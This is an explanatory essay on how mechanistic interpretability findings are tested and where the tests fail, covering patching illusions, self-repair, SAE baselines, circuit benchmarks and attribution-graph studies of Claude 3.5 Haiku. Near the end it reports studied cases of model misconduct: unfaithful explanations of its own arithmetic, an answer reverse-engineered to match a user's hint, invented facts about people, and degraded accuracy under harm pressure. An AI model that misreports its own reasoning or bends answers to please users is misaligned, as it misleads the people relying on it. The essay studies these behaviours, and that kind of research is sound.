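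Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. It tested the explanation that two heads check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and for an opening bracket at the start, while another checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Two partial versions of the explanation preserved 88 and 84 percent of the model's performance, but the full version preserved 72 percent. More detailed explanations allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

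For induction heads, the simple explanation preserved 35 percent of performance, and a refined version, in which the heads compare three consecutive tokens, preserved 86 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, because Redwood Research chose text where induction is likely to help and compared average losses, which can let mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

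Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one an activation represents. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the group gave up interpretability research partly because the method's results were disappointing, and that he doubts anyone has produced a very faithful explanation outside toy models.

Causal abstraction starts from a complete algorithm and tests whether the network behaves like it under intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm uses one variable per pair to record whether the shapes match, then compares the two variables.

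Take the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In a second input, (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), the second pair does match. If the algorithm runs on the first input but takes its second variable from the second input, both variables are "match" and the answer becomes "true". The researcher then does the same to the network, replacing the activations thought to hold that variable, and checks whether its answer also becomes "true". This is an interchange intervention. The score over many of them is

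interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and its output matched the algorithm's on every swap. The score tests more than ordinary accuracy does. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so a network could memorise every answer without computing either variable, and swaps would reveal this. The score should still be compared with a baseline, because a network that always answered "true" would match the algorithm on about 56 percent of random swaps.

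In a trained network, a variable may be encoded along directions that span many neurons. Distributed alignment search finds such variables by learning a rotation of the activations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who have to choose which alignments to test may choose the wrong ones and miss a structure that is there. A correct hypothesis about the network's algorithm may therefore get a low score.

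### An algorithm recovered almost in full

The clearest success concerns modular addition, which works like a clock (on a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2). In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method, which represents numbers as angles.

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network holds the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them through identities such as

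cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1, but its neighbour 3 scores almost as high, with cos 30° = 0.87. Adding scores from a second frequency, in which each hour is 150 degrees, separates them. At that frequency the right answer scores 1 again and 3 scores −0.87, so their combined scores are 2 and 0, and no other wrong answer gets more than 1. In the real network, a handful of such frequencies together pick out the right answer from 113 possible answers.

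This explanation predicts that the network depends on those key frequencies and no others. Redwood Research recounts that ablating the key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while ablating random other frequencies had no effect. The second result rules out the possibility that removing any frequency would do similar damage. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one researcher also reports that the explanation held up well under causal scrubbing.

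The conditions were unusually favourable because the network had one layer and performed a single task with an exact mathematical solution. Researchers can also check all 12,769 possible inputs. By contrast, GPT-2's heads take part in many tasks besides IOI, and Wang and colleagues tested them on sentences from just 15 templates.

### Which published circuits pass statistical tests?

Saying that a circuit keeps 87 percent of a model's performance leaves open whether 87 percent is good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set fixed standards and applied them to six published circuits, treating each as a set of connections between heads and MLPs. Their three strict tests are:

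- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should do better than the full model about half the time. The test allows anything between 40 and 60 percent.
- **Independence:** once the researcher disables the circuit, the score of what remains should carry no information about the full model's score on the same example.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than a superfluous one usually does. To find out how much superfluous connections matter, the team added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing parts of them.

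Two of the circuits come from programs that researchers had compiled into transformers, so they already knew the correct circuits. Of the others, the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
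| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Neither GPT-2 circuit passed any of the strict tests. The equivalence test is very demanding, because a circuit that does even slightly worse than the model on every example fails it. But passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the test detected no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a departure.

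Both GPT-2 circuits did pass an easier test, proving significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those with 90 percent of the model's connections. Random circuits that large are still easy to beat because they can easily miss a connection the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it contains all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. Passing the test shows that researchers found connections that matter, but not that they found the whole mechanism.

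The GPT-2 circuits also contain unnecessary connections. The team could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20 percent of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every head in the IOI circuit contributes, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not.

### What each kind of evidence supports

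A test can succeed and still not support the conclusion a researcher draws from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, sort claims using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each step up the ladder requires stronger evidence. Their main example is refusal:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
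| Association: a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model uses this information to refuse |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: an analysis of one prompt that the model answered | With this change, the model would have refused this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

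Most patching experiments can show that intervening on some set of components is enough to change the output, but calling that set "the circuit" implies that no other set would do. That inference is unsafe because backup name movers can take over when the name movers are ablated.

Joshi and colleagues also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5 percent of them, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. The figure is 47 percent if some conventional phrases aren't counted. Language models classified the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The scheme also always treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word loosely. The result is better evidence that papers word their claims carelessly than that their findings are wrong.

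Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing an activation and rerunning the prompt isn't enough to support a counterfactual claim, the top step of the ladder, because the researcher also needs a model of what would have stayed the same. That seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves. A researcher has all of the network's equations and can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed, and Geiger and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate the weather or an economy so precisely. The objection does hold for claims about concepts, since a change meant to add honesty may also add formality. Joshi and colleagues also class causal scrubbing as interventional in one place and counterfactual in another.

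Researchers can know that a component has an effect without knowing what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The immediate effect came partly from the sudden disturbance to other regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself does.

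Hu and colleagues therefore propose that researchers first ask whether they have chosen the right thing to study, such as a neuron, an attention head or a pattern across many neurons, and whether the model uses the information they found there. Researchers would then work out what operation each part performs, how the operations depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or other models. At every stage they would check how far the result depends on the method of measurement. They may have to start again with a different object of study. For instance, if two models run the same algorithm on different heads, the algorithm is a better object of study than the heads.

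The proposal shows how far a study has progressed, though it adds no new test and sets no threshold for success. Wang and colleagues made substantial progress on IOI, because they separated position from name and traced how the heads depend on one another. They made much less progress on whether the explanation holds in other models. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

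## How far can these tests be trusted?

Intervening on a network can mislead a researcher in two ways. The output may change as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use the proposed mechanism, or it may stay the same even though the model does use it. Researchers have found both problems in real language models. On very small networks, they have also found many different explanations that pass the same test. Controls and additional evidence address much of this, but they don't guarantee that an explanation is the only one that fits. Successful tests are therefore more useful for ruling out rival explanations than for proving the one that remains.

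### Patching through a dormant pathway

An attention head or MLP layer can carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers often patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction *v* of length one, the formula is

patched = original + ((source − original) · *v*) *v*

where the source is the activation from the other run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route the model never normally uses.

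They illustrate this with a toy network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden numbers are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from its run on 5 along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The output should change this way if the direction stored the input, but the input is actually stored in the third number, which is still 1. The patch moved the activation by an amount that depended on how much the first number differed between the two runs, and this raised the second number from 0 to 2.

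MLP layers have many directions in which this effect could occur. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small compresses 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues studied the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John" using distributed alignment search, which learns directions from data. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They found the same effect in factual recall, where patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit. This may explain why ROME can change a fact at a layer that doesn't store it.

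To check whether a patching result is an illusion, researchers split the patched direction into a part that the next weight matrix discards and a part that it keeps, then patch only along the part it keeps. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that the output weights keep is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the part has a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling it to length one brings the output back to 5. Rescaling the kept part of the misleading direction also gives 5, so we can't tell from a network with a single output whether the check works.

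Wu and colleagues' objection to the language-model evidence is stronger. Patches along the learned MLP directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2 percent of the time, while GPT-2 completes 91.6 percent of the sentences correctly. They regularly see scores of about 85 percent in their own work, so they conclude that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured the fall in the logit difference, which can fall a lot without changing the answer. For instance, a fall from 3.5 to 0.5 is an 86 percent reduction, but "Mary" still has the higher logit.

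The reply also rejects the word "illusion", arguing that a direction that can change the output is a real fact about the network. That is fair if the aim is to describe what a network could do, but not if the hypothesis is about what it does on ordinary text. Researchers also cannot reject a patch just because it puts the network in a state that no input produces. Patching the correct direction in the toy network also gives such a state, (1, 0, 5).

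Other evidence is needed, and Makelov and colleagues give an example. They found a direction in the part of GPT-2 where earlier circuit analysis had suggested the model represents the position of the names. They then confirmed the direction's role with experiments on the mechanism as well as the output. They also argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

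### When other components compensate

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because a component can matter even if removing it barely changes the output. In GPT-2, backup heads took over when researchers disabled the three heads that copy the right name. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can be measured by comparing two effects:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

The direct effect of removing a component is how much the output changes when the researcher holds later components fixed, and the total effect is how much it changes when they can respond. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to a logit difference of 5. Removing the head should lower the difference to 3 if later components are held fixed, but might lower it only to 4.5 if they respond. The direct effect is then 2, the total effect is 0.5, and the gap of 1.5 is self-repair. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect,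 so it would understate the head's importance by a factor of four.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later attention layers compensated for an ablated one, which they called the "Hydra effect". It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that would be expected to encourage backups because it randomly disables parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair after ablating individual heads in models of several families and sizes. As Hu and colleagues note, the compensation was partial and varied between inputs, so a single correction factor can't remove it.

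Some self-repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup mechanism. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing logits, so removing one contribution can shrink the divisor and make the others count for more. If a head contributes 2 of a total of 10 and the model divides by 5, the logit difference is 2. If the head is removed and the divisor stays at 5, the difference falls to 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. But if the divisor falls to 4.8, the difference is 1.67, and rescaling has repaired about 17 percent of the drop. Rushing and Nanda attribute the repair of up to 30 percent of the direct effect to this process.

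Path patching helps because it can isolate the direct route to the output. Ablating several heads together can also reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Another problem is that more than one explanation can fit the same network, and this would remain true even if every intervention were perfectly clean. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, such as exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for the team to list all the candidate explanations. Different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the team instead started with candidate algorithms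 and looked for them in the network, several algorithms matched, and one algorithm could match in several places.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. It answers "true" if the number in the last column is above 0.5:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | First − 2 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher might think the first neuron represents whether at least one input is 1, while another might think it counts the 1s. Swapping neuron values between inputs can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same true or false answer for every possible swap. For example, if the first neuron is 2 and the second is 0, both predict "true".

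The researchers could settle the disagreement by looking at the number before the network turns it into an answer. Changing the first neuron from 1 to 2 while the second stays at 0 raises that number from 1 to 2, so the neuron carries a count. What a researcher can identify therefore depends on which interventions and measurements are available. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

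Researchers who only want to predict this network's answers may not need a unique explanation, because either account of the first neuron predicts them. The choice between them matters if another part of a larger network also takes input from the neuron, because that part might use the count.

Claims about something broader than a particular component can also be safer. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier studies found that the algorithms in some circuits stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even when different heads carried them out. Separately trained SAEs can learn different individual features while recovering much the same subspace, or set of directions, overall.

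### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network responds to swaps of its internal values as a proposed algorithm would. The test needs an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and changed variables back into activations. If the map is too flexible, it can solve the task itself.

In the earlier task with four shapes, the algorithm's variables record whether each pair matches, and there are 81 possible inputs. Suppose an untrained network gives each input a different activation, and that for each possible answer, some activation produces it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table that lists, for every activation, whether each pair matches. When a researcher changes one of the variables, the map can supply an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network then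 seems to follow the algorithm, even though the map, rather than the network, determines which pairs match.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, some map will match any given network to any given algorithm. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models scored 100 percent on swaps in the task with "Mary" and "John" when the maps were flexible enough, even though these models can't do the task. Wu and colleagues, in their reply on patching illusions, had treated a score of 100 percent as showing that the algorithm faithfully explains the network under the interventions tested. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, such a score has little value unless the map is restricted.

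Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which changes the axes in the same way for every input and so can't treat each activation separately. This makes a high score much harder to get by accident, but the test then relies on the model encoding the variable linearly. Models encode some concepts nonlinearly, so a low score may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple.

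Researchers who allow a more complicated map can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and test both on new inputs. If both score 95 percent, the result is no evidence of what training produced. If the trained network scores 95 percent and the untrained one 55 percent, the gap is some evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm. Researchers still have no agreed way to decide how complicated the map may be.

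### Untrained networks as a control

SAEs need a similar control. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had a language model label the features. These features got interpretability scores broadly similar to those of features from trained transformers. Joshi and colleagues cite this as a warning that labels can score well even on random structure.

Labels are usually tested by whether they predict the text on which a feature will be active, which makes a high score less surprising. A random network still gives every occurrence of "Paris" the same starting vector, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to "Paris", and the label "Paris" will accurately predict where that feature is active. The feature is real, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned. Random layers may preserve such structure or even add to it.

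Some SAE features from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, so the experiment doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in these models. However, average scores don't separate such features from simple ones, such as those for individual words. A random-weight baseline, together with some measure of how complex the features are, would better indicate what training has added.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known warning in neuroscience. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and found apparently active brain regions when they didn't correct for the number of places they had tested. An interpretability researcher who tries thousands of features against one behaviour has the same problem. With 10,000 irrelevant features and a 1 percent chance of a false positive for each, about 100 will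 appear related to the behaviour.

### How circuits vary with the method

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the rest of the model. The averages that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2's name circuit still contain the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. If they had used zeros, the circuit might also have had to supply that information. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that scores for published circuits were highly sensitive to such choices. They concluded that the type of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform.

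The score can also depend on how researchers average the results. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 112.5 percent. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees "90 percent faithful" needs to know which calculation produced it.

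Automated methods add another source of variation. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a form of attribution patching that scores connections, multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by an average gradient:

estimated effect = (clean − corrupted) × average gradient between them

Averaging the gradient helps when a connection has an effect only beyond some threshold. If the output is max(0, *a* − 1) and *a* rises from 0 to 3, the output changes by 2. The gradient is 0 at the start and 1 at the end, so multiplying the change in *a* by just one of these gives an estimate of 0 or 3. The average gradient between the two points is ⅔, which gives the correct estimate of 3 × ⅔ = 2.

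In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG by resampling its inputs, rewording prompts, changing its settings and adding noise. The circuits it found varied a lot. They propose treating a circuit as a statistical estimate and reporting how much it changes across repeated runs. A connection found in 95 of 100 resampled datasets deserves more confidence than one found in 40. Reporting this variation wouldn't correct a bias shared by every run, such as one caused by an unsuitable ablation.

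### Benchmarks with known or shared answers

A method is easier to judge on a network whose circuit is already known. Gupta and colleagues (2024) created InterpBench for this purpose by training small transformers to follow chosen algorithms. During training, they swapped activations between inputs, rewarded the network for responding as the algorithm would, and penalised it when components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The resulting models have known circuits, and their weights resemble those of an ordinary trained network more closely than the weights of a network compiled from a program do.

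In InterpBench's comparison of circuit-finding methods, ACDC and EAP-IG were among the strongest. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, so it needs many more runs of the model than EAP-IG, which estimates their effects from gradients. The benchmark's main limitation is that its models are deliberately trained to have no backup routes outside the circuit, which ordinary training does not prevent. A method that succeeds on InterpBench can therefore still give misleading results on an ordinary model, where backup routes may compensate for a removed connection (self-repair).

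The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, or MIB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), tests every method on the same problems, mostly using ordinary language models. It covers four tasks and five models. Since nobody knows the full circuits in most of these models, MIB scores a proposed circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour at different circuit sizes. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. These scores make methods comparable, but they don't establish that the highest-scoring circuit is unique.

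MIB's other track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples of the variable, performed best. SAE features did no better than the individual entries of the activation vector, which need no second network. SAEs are at a disadvantage here because they aren't trained to find the variable, but the result still raises the question of whether learned features are the right units for an explanation.

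### Should explanations use neurons?

This question became a public dispute in October 2026, when Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons in language models have a clear role and that researchers should study them directly instead of first training an SAE. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, an OpenAI project estimated in 2023 that only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

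Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its training history shows how each led to the next, though someone who saw only the final neuron might call them unrelated. Cammarata believes that many apparently mixed neurons developed this way. The essay also reinterprets the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars as a detector of a V shape they share.

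The 90 percent estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating it as a precise score. Including a neuron's weaker activity brings in texts that are less closely related. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A stricter researcher could count these responses as separate jobs while agreeing on when the neuron fires.

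Tigges and colleagues therefore tested whether descriptions of neurons lead to correct predictions. Given a description, a language model could distinguish text on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is useful, but Heap and colleagues' result shows why such a score needs an untrained network as a control. In a second test, which has more bearing on what the neuron does, the team replaced strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron. They also used descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than they did on anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

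Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, looked more closely at what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers an earlier concern that each layer might use its own code. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

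Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with selected neurons worked about as well as trained steering methods. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though they beat keyword searches. These results support the view that neurons are useful units, but another unit could still describe the same computation better.

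Several researchers think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work. Hilton's estimate doesn't contradict the 90 percent figure, because a person can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together. Cammarata also says it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

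Evidence from AlexNet, an older image classifier, suggests that combinations of neurons are better units of explanation than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand. But Cammarata attributes many of the unreadable neurons in early image models to their architecture, so both sides can accept this result and still disagree about current language models.

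inneratom-ai raises a more specific doubt about the evidence from language models. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron in it may seem to specialise in law simply because it sees little else. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues used routes tokens less by their content, so the same explanation may not apply to it. The sceptics have not yet run that check, but they do plan a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

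Neither readability nor sparsity can settle the dispute alone. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as SAE features, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Hu and colleagues want researchers to test their choice of unit, and they point to evidence from the prefrontal cortex. Information about a task can remain readable from a population of cells there even after researchers exclude every cell that is individually selective for it. In the equivalent experiment on a language model, researchers would remove the neurons with an obvious role in a task and test whether the remaining neurons still carry the information and the model still uses it. If so, a list of well-labelled neurons would omit part of the mechanism, even if every label were accurate.

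## What has been learned about models by looking inside them?

Researchers have found mechanisms inside language models that would have been hard or impossible to identify from outputs alone. For example, one Claude model can select a rhyming word before it starts the line, and it adds numbers by a different method from the one given in its explanation. Experiments that could have contradicted these findings support them, though many cover only a few prompts. Researchers have also been able to explain some puzzling behaviour without looking inside the models.

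Explaining a model's behaviour requires thinking of a hypothesis and testing it, and interpretability may help with only one of these steps. Researchers might see a list of active features and suspect that a model has recognised a scenario as fictional, but they could then test this just by making the scenario more realistic. To judge what interpretability contributed, we can ask whether a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, could have done the same job.

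### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then offering to customers. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Each node is a feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature raises or lowers another.

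To draw the graph, the team needed a simplified copy of the model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rewriting an activation, using 30 million features. The copy borrows its attention patterns from the original model's run on the same prompt, and extra "error nodes" make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is simple to calculate:

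effect = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the Texas feature adds 1 to the "Austin" feature. The researchers remove the least important nodes and arrows, then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test whether the model used these steps or had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the team replaced the Texas features in the original model with California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link wouldn't produce. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

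The graph describes the copy, so it can only suggest hypotheses about the original model. The follow-up tests also need careful interpretation, because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are all successes. It also can't explain why the model attends to one token and not another, because the copy of the model it analyzes takes its attention patterns as given.

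### A rhyme chosen in advance

When asked to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The team had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. Some of these lines were strained, such as one about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green".

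When the team injected the features at different tokens in the "rabbit" poem, the injection had an effect only at the line break. If the features just made the model more likely to say a word, whether or not it was planning, injecting them later in the line should also have worked.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

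A black-box study could have sampled many completions and found that the words in the middle of a line already suit the rhyme at the end, which would be some evidence of planning. But it could not have located the plan at the line break or shown that the model represented two candidate rhymes there at once.

### Addition, and a false account of it

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses something like a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph of the model's computation for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with no sign that it had switched to the school method.

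The team tested the table on an unexpected kind of text, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active there. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

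The researchers noticed that the model uses the same feature for sums and citations only by looking at texts where the feature was active, and probably nobody would have guessed it. The two routes would also be hard to infer from correct answers. Language models may also add in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that some models use a version of the clock method that small networks learn for modular addition.

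A second false account was easier to check from outside. The team asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the team changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. Anyone could run that test with a prompt and see that the model follows the hint, while the graph also shows how it does so.

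### Recognising a name

Language models sometimes invent facts about people they have no information about. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause and found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Steering along these directions could make a model refuse to answer questions about familiar names, or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions seem to affect attention heads that normally carry facts about the name to the end of the prompt.

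The SAEs were trained on the base model, but steering with them also changed the chat model's refusals, which suggests that chat training used a mechanism the base model already had.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which refusal is the default. Features for being unable to answer are active at the start of any conversation, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it didn't know. When the team activated the features for a known answer, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

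The circuit also suggested an explanation for a mistake the model made without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Contrary to prediction, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and the other interventions worked only when they were much stronger than normal activity. The circuit is therefore only part of the mechanism. A black-box study could have found, by trying many names, that models invent more about people whose names are familiar but whose work is not. But a model that refuses by default can behave identically to one that answers by default, and only an intervention could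 distinguish them.

### Wrong answers under "harm pressure"

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used similar tools to explain a more practical problem. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement that the user intended harm came before the question, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, an effect they call harm pressure.

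With two choices, 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give. A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to zero, so the result looks more like interference than a consistent strategy. The researchers considered three explanations, and each made a different prediction about the model's internals:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model now treats the wrong answer as true | The feature for a correct answer is more active on the wrong answer | It was more active on the right answer in 93 percent of cases |
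| The model selects the right answer, but a later layer reverses the choice | The attention heads that select answers still favour the right one | They often favoured the wrong one |
| Refusal features interfere with those attention heads | Suppressing the refusal features restores attention and accuracy | Suppressing one feature raised accuracy to 93 percent |

An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one, and attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. Normally, a query for "the answer to this question" matches a key for "correct answer". Under harm pressure, a second query comes from a feature the team calls "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. This query lowers the score of tokens that the model represents as harmful.

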